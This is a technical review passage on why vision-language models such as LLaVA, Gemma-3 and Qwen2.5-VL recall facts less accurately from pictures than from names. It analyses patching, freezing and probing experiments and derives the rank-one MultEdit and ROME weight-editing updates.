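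Results for a newer model in the same family look similar, though without a check on recognition. *GraphSeer* (2026), which proposes a method for finding images through a database of facts, tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 queries from each of two benchmarks. The model answered 6 and 11 percent of them from the photograph, and 8 and 14 percent when the question named the entity. The name added only 2 and 3 points, even though the model could name only 35 and 47 percent of the entities itself. Presumably the gain was small because the model did not know most of the facts. When questions are this hard, even a severe problem with recall from pictures would lower accuracy by only a few points.

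### Swapping one entity for another inside the model

To find out why recall from pictures is worse, Cohen and colleagues looked for the layer at which a pictured entity's identity passes from the visual tokens to the text. They used a method they call cross-patching. They ran a model on two photographs, each time asking it to identify the subject. At one layer, they replaced all the visual-token states in the first run with those from the second and let the first run continue. If the model names the second entity, its answer still depended on the visual tokens at that layer. If it names the first, the later positions had already received the information needed to identify it.

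In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, replacing one entity's visual tokens with another's in the first half of the network almost always changed the answer to the second entity. These swaps abruptly stopped working at about layer 20. For LLaVA-MORE, the crossover came at layer 17 with SigLIP and at layer 24 with CLIP, where it was more gradual. Swaps between different types of entity gave nearly the same result in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model could process a photograph of the basketball player LeBron James for 13 layers, receive the visual tokens of the Spotify logo at layer 14, and answer "Spotify". Swaps up to that layer had this effect for every entity tested.

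This is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLaVA has retrieved its answer by layer 4, where Basu and colleagues found their strongest effects. A swap ten layers later can override whatever the words "this building" pick up from the picture in those layers. But the text positions may already have held the first identity, which the model then replaced because the swapped tokens gave strong evidence for another entity. Layer 20 is therefore an upper limit on when the identity reaches them.

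Cohen and colleagues checked this by blocking attention from the text to the visual tokens, which adds no competing evidence. When they blocked it throughout the second half of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer name the entities. Blocking only the last third had little effect. The model evidently needs to attend to the visual tokens somewhere around layers 15 to 20, even if it could attend to them in every earlier layer. Blocking the early layers instead reduced accuracy gradually, and the model could still name most entities when it started attending to the image quite late.

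### Freezing the visual tokens

The identity might still be present in the visual tokens long before the text positions collect it. To test this, Cohen and colleagues stopped updating the visual tokens at a chosen layer $s$ and kept presenting the same states to the rest of the model up to layer 20:

$$h_{v}^{(\ell)} = h_{v}^{(s)} \quad \text{for } s \le \ell \le 20$$

$h_v$ stands for the states at all the visual positions. The model updates the states of the question tokens as usual, and these tokens can attend to the frozen states. If the model still names the entity, the states at layer $s$ already contained enough information to identify it.

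Freezing the tokens from the start left almost half of the entities recognizable to LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP, and over 30 percent with CLIP. For those entities, the vision encoder had done enough processing before the language model began. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing in the language model. Each additional layer before the freeze made a few more entities recognizable, and the model caught up with the two LLaVA-MORE versions only when the freeze began at about layer 13.

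The test probably underestimates how early the identity is available. A middle layer normally receives visual tokens that all previous layers have updated, and it may be unable to use states from layer 2 even if they contain the right information. Success under freezing is therefore more informative than failure.

### Do too few layers remain?

Cohen and colleagues propose that the model uses so many layers to identify the entity that too few remain to recall the fact. If LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies the person in the photograph at layer 20, it has 12 layers left. When the question contains the name, the early layers can start to gather facts at the name's last token, as in the text experiments of Geva and colleagues. Those layers can't use an identity that reaches the text tokens only at layer 20.

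The idea comes from research on text models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examines questions that need two facts in sequence, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands?" The lower layers identify the intermediate entity, here Seattle, and the upper layers use it to find the answer. If the first step finishes too late, the computation may already have passed the layers that hold the knowledge needed for the second. To test this, the researchers fed an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. The model then often correctly answered questions it had previously got wrong.

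Some observations about pictures fit this account. When asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, the models often gave that person's own name, as if they had completed only the first step. Ashok and colleagues found that in LLaVA, correct answers gained most of their probability in layers 15 to 25, while answers that gained it later were often wrong. Neither observation is strong evidence. A model that never learned who someone's spouse is might also output the pictured person's name, and any source of uncertainty might delay the rise in an answer's probability. LLaVA-1.6-34B has a smaller drop than the 7B model. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to its greater depth, but the larger model also has more parameters per layer and a different backbone.

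The freezing experiment allows a better test. If layers are the scarce resource, entities that the model can identify early should leave more of them for recall, and the drop between name and picture should shrink. Cohen and colleagues split the LLaVA-MORE entities into those that stayed recognizable when the freeze began before layer 5 and those that needed more processing:

| Encoder | Identified | Correct from picture (%) | Correct from name (%) | Drop (points) | Share of name accuracy lost |
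| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | Early | 26.0 | 44.2 | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP | Late | 19.2 | 34.7 | 15.4 | 45% |
| SigLIP | Early | 23.4 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Late | 16.8 | 33.8 | 17.0 | 50% |

The drop was slightly larger for entities identified early. The models were more accurate on these entities whether given names or pictures, so the entities are probably just better known. Cohen and colleagues conclude that familiarity leads to early identification, and that the models don't use the extra layers that early identification could give them.

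The last column, calculated from the reported figures, shows a somewhat smaller proportional loss for the early entities, about which the models recall more to begin with. The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but it is only 4 to 6 percentage points, and the two groups also differ in familiarity. If a shortage of layers after identification were the main cause, the loss should have been much less than 40 percent for entities that the model can identify almost entirely from the encoder's output.

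Cohen and colleagues keep the hypothesis by proposing a different bottleneck. The visual tokens may contain the identity early, but attention may not carry it to the question until the middle layers, so recall would start equally late for both groups. This fits the cross-patching results, but they did not test it by repeating those experiments separately for early and late entities. All of their interventions also used the request to name the subject, so the results show at which layer the picture stops affecting the name, but not whether a question about a spouse or a city uses the picture at the same layers. Venhoff and colleagues provide better evidence. They also discard misidentified entities, and they recover some of the lost accuracy by patching early layers or having the model reason step by step.

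### When most errors are recognition errors

Min and colleagues tested four reasoning models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) on the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a benchmark that asks about entities in pictures. The models had misidentified the entity in 76.3 percent of their wrong answers, which might seem to make the recall gap unimportant.

That percentage and the recall gap measure different things. Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of the entities, answers a share $a$ of the questions about those entities correctly from the picture, and gets everything else wrong. Recognition failures then make up this share of its errors:

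$$\text{share} = \frac{1-r}{1-ra}$$

The recall gap is the difference between $a$ and the model's accuracy on the same recognized entities when the question names them. The formula doesn't include the accuracy with names, so a model can have a large recall gap even if most of its errors come from failing to recognize entities.

LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized 6 percent of the entities in PopVQA and answered 27.6 percent of the questions correctly. These figures imply that recognition failures account for about 96 percent of its errors, compared with 87 percent for Qwen2-VL. Yet even on the entities LLaVA recognized, its accuracy was 17.7 points lower than when the question named the entity. Cohen and colleagues removed nearly all recognition failures before measuring anything, whereas Min and colleagues counted them.

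The formula is only a guide for ViQuAE, because models can answer some of its questions without naming the entity. Qwen3.5-9B named 41.6 percent of the pictured entities but answered 55.9 percent of the factual questions about the same pictures. It may have got some answers from hints in the question or by partly identifying the entity, such as recognizing the city but not the building.

Recognition and recall are also harder to separate than the counts suggest. Min and colleagues took questions where a model named the entity correctly in only some of eight attempts, and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning from a failed attempt. Inserting a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify a painted figure as Saint Peter, raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. The details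 were strong hints, since another language model had to name the entity from them without seeing the picture. Even so, a model that detects a man's keys but does not name Saint Peter has arguably failed to recall a fact, although the researchers count this as a recognition error.

Reasoning may also narrow the recall gap itself. After a model writes "this is the Space Needle", its early layers can process the name as they would in a typed question. Min and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. They report how often the name fixed errors in which a model had misidentified the entity, but not how often it fixed the other 23.7 percent of errors, in which the model had identified the entity correctly but still answered wrongly.

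## Whether pictured entities use the language model's route to facts

When a text-only model processes the name "Space Needle", its early MLP layers add facts about the tower at the name's last token, and attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt. A multimodal model built on it has nearly the same layers. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether multimodal models use these layers the same way when given a photograph of the tower. They conclude that LLaVA models do not, because these models identify the pictured entity only after the early layers have run. According to the same study, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B do use the early layers, and they lose little or no accuracy when given pictures instead of names.

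### Fourteen models and their backbones

Venhoff and colleagues collected Wikipedia pictures of entities that GPT-4.1 could identify and had GPT-4.1 write a question about each, such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?" This gave them 15,000 questions. They first asked each multimodal model to name the entity and discarded the question if the model failed. The model then answered the question from the picture, while its text-only backbone answered it from the entity's name. They stopped when each pair of models had answered 1,000 questions.

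| Model | Design | Correct from name (%) | Correct from picture (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 | −18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 | −17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 | −16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 | −11 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 | −12 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 | −2 |
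| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 | +4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 | −5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 | −4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Native | 66 | 63 | −3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46 | 46 | 0 |

Native models have no separate backbone, so both of their scores come from the same model.

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. With 1,000 questions, chance could produce a difference of two or three points, so the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini-2.0-Flash are close to no difference. The drops in the LLaVA models are far too large to be due to chance. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the 124-billion-parameter Pixtral lost 12 points. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that training matters more. Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training used over 4 trillion tokens, whereas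 LLaVA-1.5's used about 1.2 million examples.

In this comparison, the adapter models get a picture instead of a name, but they also have different weights from the language models they are compared with, because visual training updated the backbone and may have erased some facts. The mismatch is larger for LLaVA-1.5, which the benchmark pairs with Llama-2-chat although Liu and colleagues built it on Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Cohen and colleagues avoided these differences in weights by giving names and pictures to the same model. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 39 percent of its accuracy in their test and 37 percent in this one, so the changed weights probably account for little of the drop.

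Newer models still answer less accurately when a picture replaces a concept's name. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on encyclopedic questions about cultural concepts fell by about 8 to 28 points, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop despite being strong overall. Recalling a concept's facts from text correlated only weakly with recognizing it in a picture (0.16 to 0.37), so some of the drop probably comes from concepts that a model knows by name but cannot recognize.

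### Attribution patching

Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, to find which layers matter for recall. They took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and processed each one in four steps.

1. They added random noise to the tokens that identify the entity, meaning the name in a text model and the visual tokens in a multimodal one. The spread of the noise was $\alpha\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the model's input vectors at those tokens and $\alpha$ is a multiplier.
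2. They ran the model with and without the noise and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities:

$$L = D_{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{corrupted}})$$

   This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

3. They computed the gradient of $L$ with respect to the output of every attention and MLP layer in the corrupted run. The gradient gives the rate at which $L$ would change if one number in that output changed slightly.
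4. They multiplied each gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted values and added the products over all the numbers $d$ in the output at token $t$:

$$a(t) = \left| \sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial H^{\text{corrupted}}_{t,d}} \left( H^{\text{clean}}_{t,d} - H^{\text{corrupted}}_{t,d} \right) \right|$$

The sum estimates how much $L$ would change if the experimenter restored the clean output at that token and layer. For example, if one number in the output is 1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the clean run, and its gradient is −0.2, restoring it should lower $L$ by about 0.1. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every layer and position, whereas ordinary causal tracing needs a separate run for each.

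The estimate assumes that $L$ changes linearly between the corrupted and clean values, so it becomes less accurate as the difference between them grows. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so an output that would push the model further from its original prediction can score as high as one that would bring it back. Because $L$ covers the whole vocabulary, a high score means that an output affects the prediction, but not necessarily that it restores "Seattle".

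Venhoff and colleagues chose the multiplier for each model so that $L$ was near 2, a level at which models usually gave a wrong answer without breaking down. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed a multiplier of 6, while the others needed 1 or 2. Stronger noise makes the clean and corrupted values differ more, especially in the early layers just after the noise enters, so it might inflate Qwen's early scores. Noise strength is unlikely to explain the scores for Gemma-3-12B, which had the same multiplier as two of the LLaVA models.

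### Two sites in text models, one in LLaVA

| Model and input | Early layers at the entity's tokens | Middle-to-late layers at the last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only backbones, given the name | Yes | Yes |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, given the picture | No | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given the picture | Yes | Yes |

Both sites include attention and MLP layers. The early one corresponds to the site that Meng and colleagues found at the subject's name.

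The later site alone is weak evidence of where a model retrieves a fact, because text models have it too. *Relation Before Entity* (2026), a study of four text-only architectures, supports Geva and colleagues' finding that, at the last token, the relation takes effect before the entity does. Activity at the later site is therefore normal even when the prompt names the entity. The informative result for LLaVA is that the early site is missing.

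LLaVA had answered every question in this analysis correctly. It thus recalled 100 facts from pictures without a visible early site at the visual tokens, so it must have another way to retrieve at least some facts. Venhoff and colleagues do not identify it. Later MLP layers may hold some of the same facts, or the early contribution may be too spread out across 576 tokens to show up in the scores.

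A different method supports the early site in Gemma and Qwen. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", followed by the tower's name or picture and a question about its location. They used only entities the model recognized and facts it could recall from both name and picture without the false statement. They switched off the MLP layers, five at a time, at the entity's tokens and measured whether the model moved from the stored answer to the false one.

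With pictures, switching off MLP layers had the largest effect in the early layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in layers 9 to 14 of Ministral-3-8B. Paraselli and colleagues infer that these layers retrieve the stored fact. But switching them off might instead prevent the model from recognizing the picture, leaving it with only the false statement to rely on. That would produce a similar shift.

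A model could use the same layers for text and pictures but different components within them. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the individual attention heads and MLP neurons that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for each. For each of five tasks, including factual recall, they searched for one circuit for text and one for pictures. A circuit here is the smallest set of components that preserves at least 80 percent of the model's performance, measured by how much higher it scores the right answer than a wrong one.

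The text and picture circuits had almost no components in common at the tokens that hold the entity or other data, even in Gemma, which Venhoff and colleagues describe as reusing the same route. Across the five tasks, the overlap averaged 12 percent at the question tokens and 38 percent at the last token. Nikankin and colleagues also swapped components between the two circuits. Swapping those at the question tokens or the last token had little effect in either direction, but swapping those at the entity's tokens reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components.

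Both sets of results can be correct, because Venhoff and colleagues scored whole layers, and one MLP layer can contain two separate groups of neurons. Overlap by this measure also cannot be high when two circuits differ greatly in size, and for factual recall the picture circuits contained 8 to 20 percent of a model's components, compared with 2 to 5 percent for text. Still, the failed exchange suggests that Gemma processes a photograph of a tower differently from the tower's name, even if it does so in layers of similar depth.

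### Inserting the backbone's early outputs

If LLaVA fails because its early MLP layers never retrieve the fact, supplying their missing output should help. For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues collected 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly from the entity's name but LLaVA answered wrongly from its picture. They ran the backbone on the name, saved its early MLP outputs at the name's tokens, and inserted them into LLaVA while it processed the picture.

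LLaVA's input has no tokens for the name, so they had to choose where to insert the outputs. For every possible starting position, they used a gradient-times-difference score to estimate how far the insertion would move LLaVA from its own answer toward the backbone's. If both models predicted the same first token, the target was instead the backbone's ten most likely tokens. They inserted the outputs at the highest-scoring position, in all the chosen layers at once, and then generated LLaVA's answer.

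On average, this corrected 35 percent of the answers, compared with 16 percent when the same outputs were inserted at a random position. Over 300 questions, a difference of 19 points is well beyond chance, but it does not come only from restoring a missing step. The backbone's answer was always right on these questions, so using the score to choose a position meant choosing the one where an insertion would push hardest toward the right answer. The random baseline did not involve this selection. Venhoff and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one for each model.

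A better control would choose the position the same way but insert outputs for another entity, or outputs from late layers. The comparison between layer ranges partly serves as such a control. Recovery declined with larger ranges, which Venhoff and colleagues take as evidence that the early layers matter most.

The backbone produced the inserted outputs after reading the name, so they contain both the entity's identity and facts about it. LLaVA can use this information when it is supplied, which is consistent with a missing early step. But even a perfect recovery would not establish that LLaVA's own MLP layers would retrieve the fact if they received the identity in time.

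Back-patching tests more directly whether lateness is the problem. As in *Hopping Too Late*, the experimenter feeds later states back into earlier layers, here the states of the visual tokens, so that the early MLP layers receive a more fully processed version of the picture. This corrected only 13 percent of the answers, fewer than inserting the backbone's outputs at random. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the procedure moved states from layers 6–16 to layers 1–11, only five layers earlier.

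Nikankin and colleagues searched many combinations of layers and kept the best. Accuracy on factual questions about pictured entities rose by 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 2.4 in Pixtral-12B, while the gaps between questions that named the entity and questions that pictured it were 5, 14 and 38 points. In Qwen and Gemma, the same treatment helped text prompts more than image prompts for over half of the layer combinations, so the small gains may reflect extra processing. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may need more processing at the question tokens to identify the entity.

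Nikankin and colleagues also found a gap of 14 points for Gemma-3-12B, whereas the gap was zero in the 14-model benchmark. The results most likely differ because Venhoff and colleagues discarded every entity that the model could not name, while Nikankin and colleagues describe no such check. Gemma's perfect score therefore applies only to entities it recognizes. The text and picture versions of Nikankin and colleagues' task also contained different numbers of prompts.

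### When the entity becomes readable

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layer at which the entity's identity appears. They used 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, had GPT-4.1 write a factual question for each, and averaged the model's states over the question tokens. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the photograph's class, using a fifth of the examples, about ten per class.

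In the three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. GPT-4.1 had access to the class when it wrote each question, so the wording of some questions may have hinted at the class, but that should have helped the LLaVA probes as well.

ImageNet classes are mostly kinds of things, such as dog breeds, and even Gemma might need more layers to recognize an individual tower. The probe's position is a bigger problem. In text models, the early site is at the entity's own tokens, so the corresponding test would probe the visual tokens. Probing the question tokens measures when information reaches them, which may be much later than when the visual tokens contain it.

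Freezing experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that this difference is real, since the visual tokens in one version of LLaVA-MORE were enough from the start to identify almost half of the entities. The late rise in LLaVA's probes may therefore reflect slow transfer of information from the picture to the question as much as slow recognition.

An entity's identity could also be present in the visual tokens in a form that early MLP layers cannot use, since those layers learned from word vectors. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with word vectors only in LLaVA models, where they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.06 to 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Nikankin and colleagues provide some evidence about Gemma-3-12B, where the visual tokens closely resembled the tokens of a matching text through most of the network. In other models, the resemblance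 grew more slowly.

Paraselli and colleagues nevertheless found signs of late recognition in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After reading a false statement about a building's location, Gemma gave its stored answer for 2 percent of buildings when the question used the building's name and for 83 percent when it used a picture. When the researchers inserted visual token states from later layers into the first layer, the rate for pictures fell toward the rate for names in both models and in Ministral-3-8B. The models could apparently connect the picture to the false statement once the visual tokens had been processed further.

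This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Gemma and Qwen resolve the entity from the first layers on. Their early visual tokens may be specific enough for MLP layers to add facts, but not similar enough to a written name for attention to match the two. Another result from the same study fits this explanation. The models accepted the false statement more often when it referred to the same photograph instead of a name ("The entity pictured is located in Tokyo"). The effect weakened when the statement came with a different photograph of the same entity.

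### Letting the model write the name first

If late recognition is the problem, writing down the entity's name before answering should help. To test this, Venhoff and colleagues repeated the benchmark with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. The gap here is accuracy from the name minus accuracy from the picture:

| Model | From picture, direct (%) | From picture, with reasoning (%) | Gap, direct (points) | Gap, with reasoning (points) |
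| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 48 | 5 | −3 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56 | 71 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 79 | 4 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28 | 37 | 16 | 8 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23 | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19 | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 43 | 2 | −8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 46 | 0 | −5 |

The Pixtral models fit the hypothesis well. Reasoning raised Pixtral-12B's score by 12 points with pictures, but its backbone's score by only 4 points with names. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points and Gemma-3-12B gained 6, although neither had much of a gap to close, so reasoning must also help with pictures for some other reason. Differences between the prompts may partly explain this. With a picture, the model had to describe the image and identify the entity in three to four sentences, whereas with text it had to give two to three sentences of background.

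Reasoning helped least in some of the models with evidence of a missing early site. LLaVA-MORE improved no more than its backbone, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell further behind its own. Venhoff and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.5-7B's result to badly structured responses, which is plausible for a small, older model. But these results mean that most of the supporting evidence from reasoning comes from models whose layers they did not examine.

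Later studies are also less encouraging about prompting. Paraselli and colleagues asked models to identify the entity and reason about it, which narrowed the gap between names and pictures from about 27 to 16 points in Gemma-3-12B but slightly widened it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The models had to choose between a stored fact and a false statement, so the result may not apply to plain recall. In *TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark that replaces words in text questions with pictures, no prompting strategy reduced the gap, but reasoning models had a smaller gap than other models, so training a model to reason may help more than prompting it to.

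### Reconciling the two accounts of LLaVA

Basu and colleagues found strong effects in LLaVA's MLP layers 1 to 4, at the words "this building". Venhoff and colleagues found no early site in LLaVA at all. The two experiments damage different parts of the input:

| | Basu and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | The words "this building" | The visual tokens |
| Unchanged | The photograph | The question |
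| Early effect in LLaVA | At "this building", MLP layers 1 to 4 | None |

When an experiment changes the words but not the photograph, restoring the early states at "this building" may only direct the later layers back to the photograph. That can restore the answer "Seattle" regardless of what the early layers took from the picture.

When noise covers the photograph instead, the words stay the same, so early states at "this building" can differ only through what attention has brought from the visual tokens. If early MLP layers at those words used the tower's identity to retrieve its city, restoring their output should matter here too. The attribution scores show no such effect, but Venhoff and colleagues grouped all the question tokens together, which could hide a small effect at two of them.

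Basu and colleagues also tried noise before they turned to replacing words, and they found no early site either, so damaging the picture has not exposed early factual recall in LLaVA in either study. Most likely, the early layers at "this building" settle what the question refers to and the model retrieves the fact later. This is an inference from the two designs, and Venhoff and colleagues do not discuss the earlier study. The two studies agree better about the end of the process, since the attention layers that carry information to the last token in LLaVA, 16 and 17, fall within the later site.

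To test this explanation, an experimenter could keep the photograph of the Space Needle, ask "What color is this building?", and replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal" as before. The answer is visible, so LLaVA doesn't need a stored fact about the tower. If restoring layers 1 to 4 brings back the color as strongly as it brings back the city, the effect in those layers is not specific to factual recall.

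The deciding experiment would change the pictured entity and keep the question fixed. The clean run would use a photograph of the Space Needle and the corrupted run one of the CN Tower, both with the question "Which city is this building located in?" The experimenter would then restore MLP outputs from the clean run separately at the visual tokens, at "this building" and at the last token. If Basu and colleagues are right, restoring layers 1 to 4 at "this building" should move the answer from "Toronto" toward "Seattle". If Venhoff and colleagues are right, restoring early layers at those words or at the visual tokens should have little effect, and restoring middle-to-late layers at the last token should change the answer.

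Nikankin and colleagues come closest to running this experiment. They keep the factual questions the same and change the pictured person or landmark, but they did not test LLaVA, and they relied on gradient estimates. The experiment on LLaVA would also need a version with a blank or noisy second picture, because a restored state could carry the fact and still fail to override the CN Tower photograph.

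## Changing a fact with a closed-form weight update

Basu and colleagues supported their account of LLaVA's early layers by editing one of them. Their method, MultEdit, changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer to one question about one photograph. It computes the new weights with a formula, without training the model. The same formula shows which other questions and photographs will also get the new answer.

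### An MLP layer as a memory

MultEdit adapts ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method with which Meng and colleagues moved the Space Needle to Paris in GPT. Both methods treat part of an MLP layer as a memory. In GPT, the layer computes its output $m$ from the incoming vector $h + a$ in two stages:

$$k = \sigma\bigl(W_{in}\,\gamma(h + a)\bigr), \qquad m = W k$$

The function $\gamma$ normalizes the incoming vector, $W_{in}$ expands it to a longer one, and $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function. The projection matrix $W$ then turns the result, $k$, into the layer's output, $Wk$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ the key and $Wk$ the value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key represents the tower, and the value holds the information this layer adds about it.

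One matrix can store many key-value pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, then $W$ stores the pairs well when $WK \approx V$. Perpendicular keys would each return exactly their own value, but a model stores far more pairs than a key has dimensions, so the keys must overlap. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a fuzzy lookup, in which a new key returns a weighted sum of the stored values. No row of the matrix stores only facts about the Space Needle, so an editor can't change one of those facts just by overwriting a row.

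The equation $m = Wk$ describes how the layer works. The hypothesis is that the key-value pairs correspond to facts, so that changing the value for one key changes one fact. ROME was a test of this hypothesis.

### How ROME writes a fact

ROME first computes a key for the subject. The key for "Space Needle" varies with the words before it, so Meng and colleagues put 50 random token sequences in front of the name and averaged the keys. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) explains that averaging keeps the key from representing only one phrasing, which helps the edit carry over to paraphrases.

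The second step finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Meng and colleagues replaced the layer's output at the name's last token with an adjustable vector and optimized it by gradient descent. They also penalized changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's information about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

The last step changes $W$ so that the key returns the new value while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible:

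$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that many keys share. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

Meng and colleagues tested the update with 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 100 percent of the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of their paraphrases. They also tested related subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The true answer was more probable than the new one for 75.4 percent of these, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit.

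### MultEdit step by step

An editor who wants LLaVA to place a photographed tower in another city has no name from which to take a key. Basu and colleagues use the visual constraint instead:

1. They run the model on the photograph and the question "Which city is this building located in?" At the last token of the constraint, "building", they record the key $k$ that enters the projection matrix of the chosen layer.
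2. They treat the layer's output at that token as an adjustable vector $z$ and optimize it to make the new answer $o^*$ as probable as possible, given the visual tokens $v_1 \dots v_N$ and the text tokens $e_1 \dots e_M$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; -\log P(o^* \mid v_1 \dots v_N,\, e_1 \dots e_M)$$

3. They choose new weights that turn $k$ into $z^*$ but stay close to the old weights $W$:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{\hat{W}} \; \|\hat{W}k - z^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat{W} - W\|^2$$

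The coefficient $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method penalizes changes to the weights. Basu and colleagues chose 0.01 after a search, and they edited layer 2, which gave the best results among the early layers.

The third step has an exact solution. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the weights is zero:

$$(W^*k - z^*)k^T + \lambda(W^* - W) = 0$$

Collecting the terms in $W^*$ gives the closed form that Basu and colleagues report:

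$$W^* = (\lambda W + z^* k^T)(\lambda I + kk^T)^{-1}$$

This seems to require inverting a matrix with thousands of rows, but one can avoid that. Multiplying both sides by $\lambda I + kk^T$ and then subtracting $W(\lambda I + kk^T)$ leaves

$$(W^* - W)(\lambda I + kk^T) = (z^* - Wk)k^T$$

Now $k^T(\lambda I + kk^T) = (\lambda + k^Tk)\,k^T$. Multiplying $k^T$ by the inverse therefore only divides it by the number $\lambda + k^Tk$, and the update becomes

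$$W^* = W + \frac{(z^* - Wk)\,k^T}{\lambda + k^T k}$$

This update is also rank-one. The vector $z^* - Wk$ is the difference between the desired output and the layer's original output. The row $k^T$ determines which inputs receive that difference.

MultEdit is simpler than ROME. It takes its key from a single run instead of averaging over contexts, has no penalty for changing what the subject is, and doesn't use $C$. The missing $C$ matters most for generalization. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard update for text models in a form that includes $K_0K_0^T$, where the columns of $K_0$ are keys of facts to preserve. Replacing that matrix with $\lambda I$ gives MultEdit's formula. MultEdit thus behaves as if the stored keys were spread evenly in all directions, so it doesn't protect the directions that the model uses most.

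### What another input inherits

Suppose a different photograph or question produces the key $k'$ at this layer. The edited layer's output is then

$$W^*k' = Wk' + \frac{k \cdot k'}{\lambda + k \cdot k}\,(z^* - Wk)$$

The first term is the output before the edit. The fraction is the share of the change that the new input receives, and it depends only on the two keys. For example, let the edit use the key $k = (3, 4)$ with $\lambda = 0.01$, so the denominator is 25.01:

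| Key on the other input | $k \cdot k'$ | Share of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 25 | 100% |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 96% |
| (5, 0) | 15 | 60% |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0% |

All four keys have length 5, so the share is almost exactly the cosine of the angle between the keys. Length also matters because the key (6, 8), which points the same way as the original but is twice as long, receives twice the change. The value of $\lambda$ hardly matters here because 0.01 is tiny next to 25, the squared length of the original key. If the original key were only 0.1 long, the original input would receive only half of the change.

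ROME's formula uses $k'^T C^{-1} k$, while MultEdit's uses $k \cdot k'$. Suppose the first coordinate is on average three times as large as the second in ordinary text, so its mean square is nine times as large, and the two are uncorrelated. ROME would then give less weight to the first coordinate, and the key (5, 0) would receive about 10 percent of the change instead of 60 percent.

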